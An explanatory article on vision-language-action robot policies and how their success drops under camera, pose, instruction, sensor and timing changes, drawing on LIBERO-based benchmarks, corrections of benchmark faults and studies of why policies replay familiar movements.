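# Robot foundation-model policies under distribution shift and low-precision inference

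## What is a robot foundation-model policy, and what can change at deployment?

A robot foundation-model policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. In robotics, a "policy" is the rule that picks a robot's next actions based on its sensor readings. "Foundation model" means that the developers took a network already trained on a large collection of images and text, then trained it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. The main kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA).

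Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that controlled physical robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Such policies can still be unreliable, because the conditions they work under may differ from those they learned under. The room may have different light, the arm may have a worn gripper, or the policy may run on a small computer that stores the network's numbers in fewer bits. Researchers call a gap between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, identifies distribution shift, open-ended variability and compounding errors as what undermines learned policies in deployment.

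### From camera image to motor command

π0.5 is a convenient example because both its developers and outside researchers have documented it closely. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, ran it on LIBERO, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot arm. In that setup the network has 3.36 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Each call to the policy starts with two camera images. A vision encoder cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. The instruction also becomes tokens, as do the arm's joint readings, which π0.5 takes in as text. The backbone, a vision-language model named PaliGemma, then processes the whole sequence (968 tokens in the version that Bukhari and colleagues profiled) in a single pass. Its intermediate results stay in memory for the action head, which Black and colleagues call the action expert, to read. The action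 expert is much smaller, with about 13% of the parameters, and sends no information back to the backbone.

The action expert generates actions by flow matching. In training, the developers combine a demonstrated sequence of actions *a* with random noise *ω* as *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, with *τ* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. At run time, the action expert starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted difference in each of 10 steps, leaving a plausible sequence of actions.

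That sequence is called an action chunk and contains several future actions from one model call. In the LIBERO setup, a chunk has 10 steps. On Physical Intelligence's own mobile robots, it has 50 steps, which cover one second of motion because the robots take 50 targets a second. On those robots, the model also first generates a subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it.

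The network outputs a list of target poses for the arms, gripper and torso, plus a speed for the wheeled base. Simple feedback controllers move each joint toward its target. Black and colleagues put no trajectory planner or collision detection between the network and these controllers, so a bad target reaches them unchecked. Other designs have more layers. The robot company Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which one network issues joint targets 200 times a second, and a separate small network turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

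### Three ways to produce an action

These policies generate actions in one of three ways. The first is to refine noise over several steps, using flow matching or the closely related method of diffusion. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 uses diffusion with 8 steps. UniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, instead generates action tokens as a chatbot generates words, finishing each one before it starts the next. OpenVLA-OFT uses a small head to predict all the numbers in an action chunk directly from the backbone's output.

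Published comparisons between these families usually also differ in backbone and data. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) held the backbone families and the training pipeline fixed and swapped the action head. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with moved cameras and other disturbances, the token-by-token design succeeded in 57.7% of attempts and ran nearly five times slower than the heads that produce a chunk in parallel. A plain direct-prediction head reached 79.0%. Flow matching reached 77.4% or 75.2%, depending on how the researchers initialized the head, and that choice also determined whether it beat a comparable direct-prediction head. The case against token-by-token decoding therefore looks solid in this setup, but the ranking of the other two is still open.

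### Imitation, and why errors compound

VLAs learn mostly by imitation, through behavior cloning. A person steers a robot through a task while the system records the camera images and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to maximize the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), the log-probability of the recorded action chunk *a* given observation *o* and instruction *ℓ*. The objective contains no term for task success and covers only situations the demonstrators encountered.

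A deployed robot works in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the cameras see next. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step. The longest LIBERO tasks allow 520 steps, and 0.999^520 is about 0.59, so about 41% of 520-step runs would contain at least one serious error. At 100 steps, the figure would be under 10%.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it treats the errors as independent. After a robot knocks a cup sideways, it faces a scene that no demonstrator recorded, so it is more likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical form of the argument. If a policy errs with probability *ε* on the situations the expert visits, then over *T* steps it can make as many as *T*²*ε* errors on the situations it creates for itself. Intuitively,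 the policy has *T* chances to go off course, each with probability *ε*, and going off course can spoil up to *T* steps.

With the numbers above, independent errors would average 0.52 per task, whereas the upper bound, *T*²*ε*, is 270. In one sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues cite, their formula gives about 99 errors. They also show how to make errors grow only in proportion to *T*, by letting the learner run, having the expert label the situations it gets into, and adding those to the training data. This works when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

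Researchers still dispute how far the classical result applies to modern policies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth comes partly from the loss function used in the older analysis. With the logarithmic loss given above and a deterministic expert that the network can represent, the bound grows only linearly with task length. If the total reward for a task is capped regardless of its length, the bound no longer depends on length.

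By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator ends up with an error exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the training data. A robot arm never reproduces a demonstrated joint angle exactly, so its error is naturally measured as a distance, which can grow. The result holds even in some systems where the physics damps disturbances by itself. Policies that can avoid this problem include those that are not smooth and those that depend on more than the current state, such as policies that use action chunks.

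Predicting actions in chunks improves performance substantially. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on LIBERO and compared single actions with chunks. Chunking raised the success rate from 19.8% to 88.7% on the long tasks and from 58.1% to 91.6% on the spatial-relations suite.

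The proposed explanation for why chunking helps is that the robot acts on an older image. This can help partly because human demonstrators pause, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy given only the present image cannot tell how long it has been waiting. An older observation has also had less time to accumulate error. A policy that chose one action per step from a deliberately old image did about as well as chunking on LIBERO but worse on Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. There, the variety of delays within a chunk also seemed to matter, much as averaging several predictors often beats relying on one.

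Theory supports this only in part. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyze, a single-action policy's error can double at every step. Executing actions in chunks of 10 lowers the growth factor to roughly 1.27 per step, but the growth is still exponential. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the physical system is stable on its own, long enough chunks keep the error from growing with task length. Success rates near 90% on long tasks suggest that errors compound considerably less in simulated tabletop work than in the worst cases. But all of these results start from a small error in familiar situations, and a change at deployment can enlarge that error before any compounding begins.

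### What can change at deployment

Four kinds of things can change at deployment: the camera images and instructions the robot receives, how its body responds to commands, how the computer runs the network, and when the actions arrive.

The most familiar changes are to the camera images and the instructions. Someone bumps the camera, the sun comes out, the table has a new tablecloth, or the user says "grab" where the training data had "pick up". The network then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its output may be wrong from the first step.

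A change in the robot's body doesn't affect the policy's inputs at first. The policy outputs the same target pose, but a worn gripper slips, or a heavy pan makes the arm sag short of the target. A new robot is the extreme case. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that success on an unfamiliar arm, the SO101, rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the developers added training data for that arm. Some changes, such as an unusual starting posture, alter both the camera view and the motion that the task needs.

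Changes in computation cannot be seen from outside the robot. The same weights can run on a different chip or a different inference engine, the software that executes the network. The most deliberate such change is quantization, which means storing or computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. These numbers include weights, which are fixed by training, and activations, the intermediate values computed for each input. Researchers call the unquantized policy "full precision", although in this field it usually runs in 16-bit floating point. Post-training quantization quantizes a trained network without retraining it. The label W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. W4A16, or simply W4, leaves the activations at 16 bits.

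Such a label does not specify which layers use fewer bits or the precision at which the chip computes. Bukhari and colleagues, for example, compress only the backbone of π0.5 and keep the action expert at 16 bits. They also point out that one widely used engine runs W4A16 files on routines that round the activations to 8 bits as well.

Changes in timing are the easiest to overlook. At 50 targets a second, the robot needs a new target every 20 milliseconds, so a call that takes 100 milliseconds lasts as long as five targets. The delayed policies of Lazzati and colleagues worked well on old images, but they had learned to predict the action for the moment of execution. With an unplanned delay, the robot carries out an action meant for a moment that has passed. Quantization can therefore affect the robot both by altering the numbers in a chunk and by altering when the chunk is ready.

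Developers accept these complications because many robots cannot rely on a distant data center. Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a VLA so far available only to selected testers, cites network delay and missing internet connections as the reasons. In 2025, Figure's *Helix* described a VLA that runs entirely on low-power graphics chips inside the robot.

Memory is scarce on the robot's computer. At two bytes per parameter, π0.5 needs 6.7 gigabytes for its weights alone, and it has to share memory with the rest of the robot's software. NVIDIA's next robot modules, due in early 2027, have 16 or 32 gigabytes. According to 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026), a Chinese news report on their announcement, the robot makers UBTECH and Agile Robots had cut their software's memory use by 15 gigabytes to move from 64-gigabyte modules to 32-gigabyte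 ones.

### LIBERO, the standard test

Most of the evidence on these changes comes from LIBERO or from benchmarks built on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created 130 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each, to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next. VLA researchers have since turned it into a general exam, and typically use four suites of 10 tasks:

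- LIBERO-Spatial: the same objects each time, with two identical bowls that only their positions tell apart.
- LIBERO-Object: a different object to pick up and place in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal.
- LIBERO-Long: longer tasks that mix all of these demands.

An attempt succeeds when every goal condition holds in the simulator, for example that the bowl is in the drawer. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Bukhari and colleagues tested full-precision policies on 1,000 or 2,000 attempts each, and all of them had success rates close to 100%.

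| Policy | How it produces actions | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching, 10 steps | 96.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Diffusion, 8 steps | 93.0% |
| UniVLA | One token at a time | 92.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Whole chunk directly | 97.5% |

Scores this high make good policies hard to tell apart, and small samples make it harder. Some quantization papers ran 50 attempts per suite. Bukhari and colleagues estimate that this leaves an uncertainty of 4.7 points either way in the four-suite average, so a real loss of three points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 attempts per policy, they could detect differences of about 1.6 points. Even with a larger sample, a score of 97% on the standard test only measures performance under familiar conditions, because the test keeps the cameras, lighting and wording of the demonstrations.

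## How much do policies lose when conditions change?

The loss depends mostly on what changes. In simulation, a new texture on the wall or table costs OpenVLA-OFT about 5 points, while a new starting pose for the arm costs it 60. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured both by altering one thing at a time in the standard LIBERO tasks. They used seven kinds of perturbation:

- Camera: the external camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turns by 2° to 10°.
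- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin at different positions.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the order with irrelevant chatter, indirect descriptions of the objects, or a different amount of reasoning.
- Light: its color, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the room or work surface gets a new texture.
- Noise: blur and similar distortions degrade the camera images.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object starts in a different place or orientation.

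The finished benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Fei and colleagues sorted them into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded, so level-5 tasks are those on which these models succeeded least often and need not involve larger physical changes.

The table gives the percentage success rates for five of the ten policies in the first analysis. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates action tokens, and OpenVLA is the older model that OpenVLA-OFT is based on.

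| Policy | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
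| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose generally reduce success the most, but the order varies by policy. UniVLA almost always fails with a moved camera, yet it handles a new starting pose better than the other four policies. Performance also depends on which cameras a policy uses. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts when the external camera was moved.

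The 59.7% average combines camera turns of a few degrees with drastic moves, such as doubling the camera's distance. There is little reason to expect a policy trained on one fixed view to handle the drastic moves, so the average is not an estimate of the loss from accidentally bumping the camera. The fairly mild losses under rewritten instructions are also ambiguous, because some policies succeed on some tasks with no instruction at all.

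### Higher scores in 2026, and a fault in the benchmark

In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest average over the whole benchmark without training on perturbed scenes, at 69.6%. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites reported averages of 83.9% for VLANeXt, an open-source VLA, and 85.7% for π0.5.

Such a score is less impressive if the model trained on similar perturbations. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in perturbed scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its average success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of that gain came from scenes with a moved camera, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but a moved camera is hardly a distribution shift for the retrained policy. With a changed starting pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

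VLANeXt's developers tried many combinations of design choices and kept the recipe with the best LIBERO-Plus success rate. This tuned the model to the test, which gives it an advantage even if it never trained on perturbed scenes. It is unclear whether perturbed training data raised either 2026 score, or by how much.

LIBERO-Plus adds the perturbation settings to the task sentence in most of its instructions. For example, a policy told to put the alphabet soup in the basket also receives text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". This affects 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks, all except those with rewritten instructions. A score for a changed camera therefore measures the combined effect of the camera change and the stray text. Users had already reported this fault, and *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect by running ten policies on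 the whole benchmark.

Ide and colleagues removed the text and reran everything. The averages below weight each suite by its number of tasks. The third column gives the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk before the policy receives a new observation.

| Policy | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data | Actions per look | Original text | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | No | 10 | 85% | 86% |
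| OpenVLA-OFT-LP | Yes | 8 | 80% | 81% |
| VLA-JEPA | No | 7 | 78% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 8 | 71% | 73% |
| X-VLA | No | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| π0.5 | No | 50 | 63% | 63% |
| EVO-1 | No | 50 | 47% | 49% |
| π0 | No | 50 | 42% | 46% |
| SmolVLA-LP | Yes | 50 | 12% | 54% |
| SmolVLA | No | 50 | 12% | 37% |

Repairing the fault changed the scores of eight of the ten policies by no more than 8.2 points on any suite, so the 2025 results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 still broadly hold. The repair had a larger effect on the two versions of SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters. On the Object suite, the version trained on LIBERO-Plus data rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, moving from far behind π0 to ahead of it.

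The loss doesn't seem to depend on the particular text. When Ide and colleagues padded the repaired instructions with neutral filler, most of the loss came back. On the standard Object suite, adding two words, such as "instead presumably", lowered the LIBERO-Plus-trained SmolVLA's score by 76 points.

The 63% for π0.5 is also far below the 85.7% that Higham and colleagues cite. The number of actions the policy executes between observations may partly explain the gap. On standard LIBERO, the same π0.5 averaged about 84% when it executed all 50 actions of a chunk and 96% when it executed only 10. Shortening the interval can also hurt, as when X-VLA fell from 91.0% to 58.2% on the long tasks after Ide and colleagues cut its interval from 30 actions to 5. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ by more than the drop that many of the perturbations cause.

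### Moved objects and changed goals

Most LIBERO-Plus perturbations leave the required movement roughly unchanged, so a policy that has memorized where the bowl stands can still succeed when the wallpaper changes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tested changes that require a different movement. They altered the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, with 50 attempts per task. Success rates for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 fell sharply when objects moved or the task changed, often to 0%. They single out π0.5 as the exception because it succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite with moved objects.

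Part of that collapse came from the test. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that the released evaluation code takes the instruction from the task file's name, which still has the old wording. In the changed-task condition, the policy therefore received the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal, so even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed. In the paraphrase condition, the policy never received the paraphrase, so the test didn't measure how well it handles one.

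Chen and colleagues corrected the instructions and tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of NVIDIA's model, with 500 attempts per condition in each suite. They did not test changed surroundings because the public release lacks the necessary files. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 93% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 96% | 92% |
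| Changed object appearance | 87% | 77% |
| Swapped object positions | 27% | 1% |
| Changed task | 26% | 20% |

The corrected results show that policies do not fail completely on changed tasks, but the losses are still severe. The tasks are feasible, since a simple scripted program with access to the true object positions completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11%. The fault did not affect the swapped-position test because its instructions stay the same, and the corrected study's 34.2% for π0.5 on the Goal suite is close to the original 38%.

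Ide and colleagues found a similar contrast with smaller displacements. On the Object suite, π0.5 and X-VLA both succeeded in about 98% of standard attempts. When the target was moved 4 to 12 centimeters, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of attempts and X-VLA in 22.1%.

### Faulty sensors and late commands

Physical disturbances can also alter the signals between a policy and its robot. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies in simulation under 22 perturbations of the images, instructions, joint and gripper readings, commands and scene, each at three strengths. Every disturbed run was paired with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same starting state. Over 93,800 runs, the policies' success rates fell from 79–97% without perturbations to 40–63% with them.

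The next table shows the percentage of its undisturbed success rate that the average policy kept. For example, a value of 50% means that a policy's success rate fell from 90% to 45%.

| Perturbation | The three strengths | Success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A shape hides 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 33% |
| Wrong gripper position and angle | Typical errors of 1, 3 or 5 cm and 5°, 10° or 15° | 39% |
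| Motion blur | Blur over 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 46% |
| Action delay | Commands arrive 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 48% |
| Distracting instruction | 1, 2 or 3 irrelevant clauses | 49% |
| Action dropout | 5%, 10% or 20% of commands become zero | 70% |
| Extra objects | 1, 3 or 5 objects | 78% |

Delay hurt every policy more than dropout did. A dropped command probably makes the robot miss one step of movement, after which the policy can use a new observation to correct, but a constant delay makes every command late, including the corrections. The longest delay was five steps, which is a quarter of a second at the 20 steps a second LIBERO runs at in the setup of Ide and colleagues. At that delay, the seven policies kept only 16% to 45% of their success.

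These averages include some near-total failures. OpenVLA-OFT performs well on the rewritten instructions of LIBERO-Plus, but a single distracting clause in LIBERO-MOR cut its success rate to 0.5% of normal. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate at the mildest setting and 0.5% at the strongest.

Ending every run after 220 steps may exaggerate the losses, because the longest LIBERO tasks normally allow 520. A robot that was only slowed by the disturbance could count as a failure. At the strongest setting, occlusion may also hide the object the policy has to find, in which case no policy could do well from that image alone.

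### Where long tasks break

A success rate also doesn't show how far the robot got through a task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, divided four simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet, into two or three milestones that the simulator can check. They ran GR00T N1.5 in 1,040 attempts, again with matched undisturbed runs. The four tasks were the only ones of 16 candidates in which the policy succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 without perturbation.

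Success averaged 73.8% without disturbances. Image blur at three increasing strengths reduced it to 55.0%, 22.5% and zero. Misplacing the robot's base by typically 2, 5 and 10 centimeters, with some rotation, lowered success by 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 percentage points. Dimming the lights made almost no difference. Turning the external camera by up to 2° did not lower success on average, but turning it by up to 10° lowered it by 13.8 points. These turns are perhaps a better guide to the effect of a bumped camera than the large moves in LIBERO-Plus.

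The milestones show how far a robot got before it failed, which the final score does not. In a kitchen task, for example, a robot that fails early may never pick up the lettuce, while one that fails late may only leave the tap on. Mild blur and a camera turn of up to 6° each lowered the final score by 18.8 points. Among the runs that each perturbation turned from success into failure, 36.4% stopped before the first milestone with mild blur, compared with 19.0% with a turned camera. With the strongest blur, all such runs stopped before the first milestone.

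The evidence is limited to one policy and 20 starting states per task. Wang and colleagues tried two other policies, but these succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 undisturbed attempts, so disturbances could hardly lower their success rates.

### Several changes at once

A real room rarely changes one property at a time. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT. Let *s*<sub>00</sub> be the success rate without perturbations, *s*<sub>10</sub> and *s*<sub>01</sub> the rates with each one alone, and *s*<sub>11</sub> the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

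*s*<sub>11</sub> / *s*<sub>00</sub> < (*s*<sub>10</sub> / *s*<sub>00</sub>) × (*s*<sub>01</sub> / *s*<sub>00</sub>).

Two perturbations that each preserve 80% of normal successes, for example, would together preserve 64% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues found that pairs consistently preserved fewer successes than independence would imply.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, looked at the individual runs behind such averages. They tested six policies on 400 combinations of a task and a starting state, applying six perturbations separately and then all together, at three strengths. The perturbations affected the camera, light, starting pose, image quality, execution of commands and wording.

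For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle strength, 13.5% of the combinations passed all six separate tests but failed the joint one, while 13.75% failed at least one separate test but passed the joint one. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average moved by only 0.25 percentage points even though 27.25% of the outcomes changed. The second group is less surprising given that a combination has six chances to fail a separate test and only one to fail the joint test.

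These switches are not always balanced. At the mildest strength, VLA-JEPA failed in 13.0% of cases when the perturbations were combined, and three quarters of those cases had passed with each perturbation applied alone.

Some of the switching may be due to chance. π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA choose actions partly at random, so two runs from the same start can end differently. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for these three policies, and the rates of both kinds of switch changed by at most 2.75 points. This confirms the rates but doesn't rule out chance, because random switches would also recur at similar rates. The OpenVLA-OFT result is stronger evidence because that policy doesn't choose actions at random.

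The two studies also seem to disagree about OpenVLA-OFT. Sawada and Kasahara found that its joint success rate at the middle strength was higher than the product of its six separate success rates, whereas Fei and colleagues found that it did worse than expected under pairs of perturbations. But the six-way product is easier to exceed because it counts the policy's ordinary failures six times. The studies also used different perturbations. It would be premature to assume that combined changes always or never do more harm than the separate losses suggest.

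### Degraded behavior in successful runs

A run can also count as a success despite a mistake that would be unacceptable in a real kitchen. Higham and colleagues describe a simulated run with a changed camera angle that LIBERO counts as a success, even though π0.5 dropped a bowl before picking it up again and putting it on the plate.

To measure such changes, they compared successful runs with and without the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, for π0.5 and VLANeXt on all four suites and OpenVLA-OFT on one. They recorded how long each run took, how far the arm traveled, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. With gripper positions *x*<sub>t</sub> at intervals of Δ*t*, they computed it as

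‖*x*<sub>t+3</sub> − 3*x*<sub>t+2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>t+1</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>‖ / (Δ*t*)³.

High jerk puts more stress on the arm and wears it out faster. For each measure, the change for a suite is the median, over its tasks, of the percentage change in the task's average.

A policy's behavior in successful runs could change substantially even when its success rate held up. In some cases, two policies had similar success rates under the same perturbation but moved very differently. The comparison covers only successful runs, so it may understate the problem. If the perturbation makes the clumsiest attempts fail, the remaining successes look better than the policy's behavior as a whole.

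### Evidence from physical robots

Almost all of these numbers come from simulators. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared performance losses in simulation with those on a physical arm in *Colosseum V2*. Their benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms and 19 perturbations, with 200 attempts for each task-perturbation pair. They trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller imitation policy without large-scale pretraining, on 100 demonstrations per task.

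Visual changes reduced the success of π0.5 by 7.7% on one-arm tasks and 9.9% on two-arm tasks, compared with about 29% on both for ACT. These smaller losses don't clearly show that π0.5, the larger model, is more robust, because it had fewer successes to lose. Its average success rates before the changes were only 21.2% and 12.6%, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues also report some losses in percentage points and others relative to the starting rate, and they don't always make clear which they are using.

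Random starting positions for the objects reduced π0.5's success by 51.4% on two-arm tasks and 12.9% on one-arm tasks. Paraphrasing the instruction reduced its two-arm success by 63.6% in relative terms, but in the corrected LIBERO-PRO test, paraphrases lowered its success by less than a point on average. The model's tolerance of new wording evidently varies, probably with the data and training used to adapt it to a particular robot.

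For the physical test, Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on five one-arm tasks and ran each task 20 times under each of seven conditions, for about 700 attempts. Simulation predicted the absolute success rates only moderately well, accounting for about half of their variation. It predicted relative losses better. After the team divided each success rate by the corresponding undisturbed rate, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average.

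This gives limited support for using simulators to estimate which changes reduce performance, because ACT is not a VLA and the seven conditions involved colors, lighting, object size and a missing instruction. They did not include a moved camera or a new starting pose, the two changes that reduced performance most in LIBERO-Plus.

Simulators are also a fair but imperfect guide to which policy is better. Ide and colleagues compared the simulated ranking of five policies with published rankings on physical robots. The rank correlation was 0.60, which without ties means that the simulated and physical rankings agreed on the order of eight of the ten pairs of policies. Adding moved objects to the simulation did not improve the match.

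Physical robots do fail when objects are moved. Chen and colleagues, who corrected LIBERO-PRO, also trained policies for a UR5e, a common industrial arm, and tested them with objects in positions absent from the demonstrations. With ordinary training, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. It succeeded 35 times when trained with the same number of demonstrations, chosen and used so that the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes.

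## Why do policies fail when conditions change, and what helps?

Researchers disagree about why a policy that succeeds in 95% of standard attempts can fail almost completely when two objects are swapped. Some think the policy has memorized positions and the instruction has little effect. Others think the instruction does matter, but only for selecting one of the movements in the demonstrations. Other failures have simpler causes than choosing the wrong movement. Moving the camera produces images that the network misinterprets, and a heavy load changes how the arm responds to the policy's commands.

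### Do policies ignore the instruction?

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions hurt OpenVLA-OFT so little that Fei and colleagues tried removing them altogether. On LIBERO-Object, the policy succeeded about as often with a blank instruction as with the real one. Success dropped significantly only on the long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the goal in the simulator to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

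Several policies, including π0 and UniVLA, succeeded almost as often when extra objects were present, but much less often when the target was in a different position. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success dropped to nearly zero, so the policies do use the images. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts, evidently using the wrist camera. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies learn where the target usually is rather than what it is, and that they largely ignore language.

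The blank-instruction test doesn't fully support the conclusion about language. Outside LIBERO-Goal, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can identify the task from the image. A policy that succeeds there without an instruction may still use one when it is given. LIBERO-Goal is a better test because all ten tasks start from the same scene. But the lack of a significant drop on that suite is hard to explain, because a policy without an instruction should have no way to identify which task to perform.

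### Familiar movements in the wrong scene

Chen and colleagues, who corrected the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, argue in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that policies use both language and vision but fail to combine them. They argue that the instruction selects a familiar movement, and the camera images only adjust how the arm carries it out.

Researchers altered LIBERO scenes and instructions in 381 attempts and labeled what π0.5 did in each. In 69% of attempts, the robot repeated a demonstrated behavior, usually the one for the original task. In 27% it did what the altered task required, or came close, and in 4% it made no coherent movement. GR00T N1.7 repeated a demonstrated behavior in 73% of attempts and did roughly what the altered task required in 14%. A second person independently labeled 117 of the π0.5 attempts, and the two labelers agreed in 91% of them on whether the robot had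 repeated a demonstrated behavior.

Four groups of attempts with π0.5 are especially informative. Each had 30 attempts.

| Change | Original behavior | Another demonstrated task | Right or nearly right | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: several parts of the task changed | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: positions swapped | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
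| Object: target moved 10 cm | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

π0.5 completes 96% of the ordinary Goal tasks, which all start from the same scene, so it must use the instruction to tell them apart. But when the instruction asked for something new, the robot usually performed one of the demonstrated tasks instead.

The Object results rule out simple replay of stored coordinates. The arm followed a target that had moved by 10 centimeters, but when two objects had traded places, it usually took the one in the target's old spot. In nine further attempts, Chen and colleagues swapped the objects and also shifted the one in the old spot. Each time, the arm accurately followed the wrong object to its new position.

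They also examined the network's internal state, meaning the intermediate results that the action head reads from the backbone. For 45 Goal attempts in which π0.5 had performed the wrong familiar task, they compared this state with the states that the ten standard instructions would produce from the same image. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the state for the task the robot had performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22.

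To test whether this state affects the movement, they replaced it during a run with the state from another task whose target was also in the scene. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs with π0.5 and 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7, compared with none of the control runs. As expected, no run completed the other task, because the replacement also cut off the action head's live camera view. In a narrower test, they replaced only the instruction's effect for a single call. The predicted actions shifted more toward the demonstration for the substituted instruction than toward those for other tasks.

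The training objective helps to explain why such a policy can arise. In flow matching, with the notation used earlier, the best possible prediction is the average

E[*ω* − *a* | *a*<sub>τ</sub>, *τ*, *o*, *ℓ*],

where *a*<sub>τ</sub> is the noisy action sequence, *o* the observation and *ℓ* the instruction. If all demonstrations for an instruction follow nearly the same path, then *ℓ* almost determines *a*, and leaving out *o* barely changes the average. A network that looks up a movement by its instruction can therefore reach almost the same training loss as one that finds the object in the image.

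### Which cue a policy relies on

Both groups blame demonstrations in which each task almost always looks the same. They disagree about whether the instruction influences the choice of movement, and much of their evidence fits either view. A robot that carries the bowl to its old destination in 30 of 30 attempts might be ignoring the new instruction or matching it to the nearest familiar one. The two explanations predict different behavior only when several tasks were demonstrated in the same scene, as in LIBERO-Goal. The switching observed there favors Chen and colleagues' explanation, at least for π0.5. Fei and colleagues ran their blank-instruction test on OpenVLA-OFT, so the two policies may differ. Running both experiments on the same policy in LIBERO-Goal would settle this.

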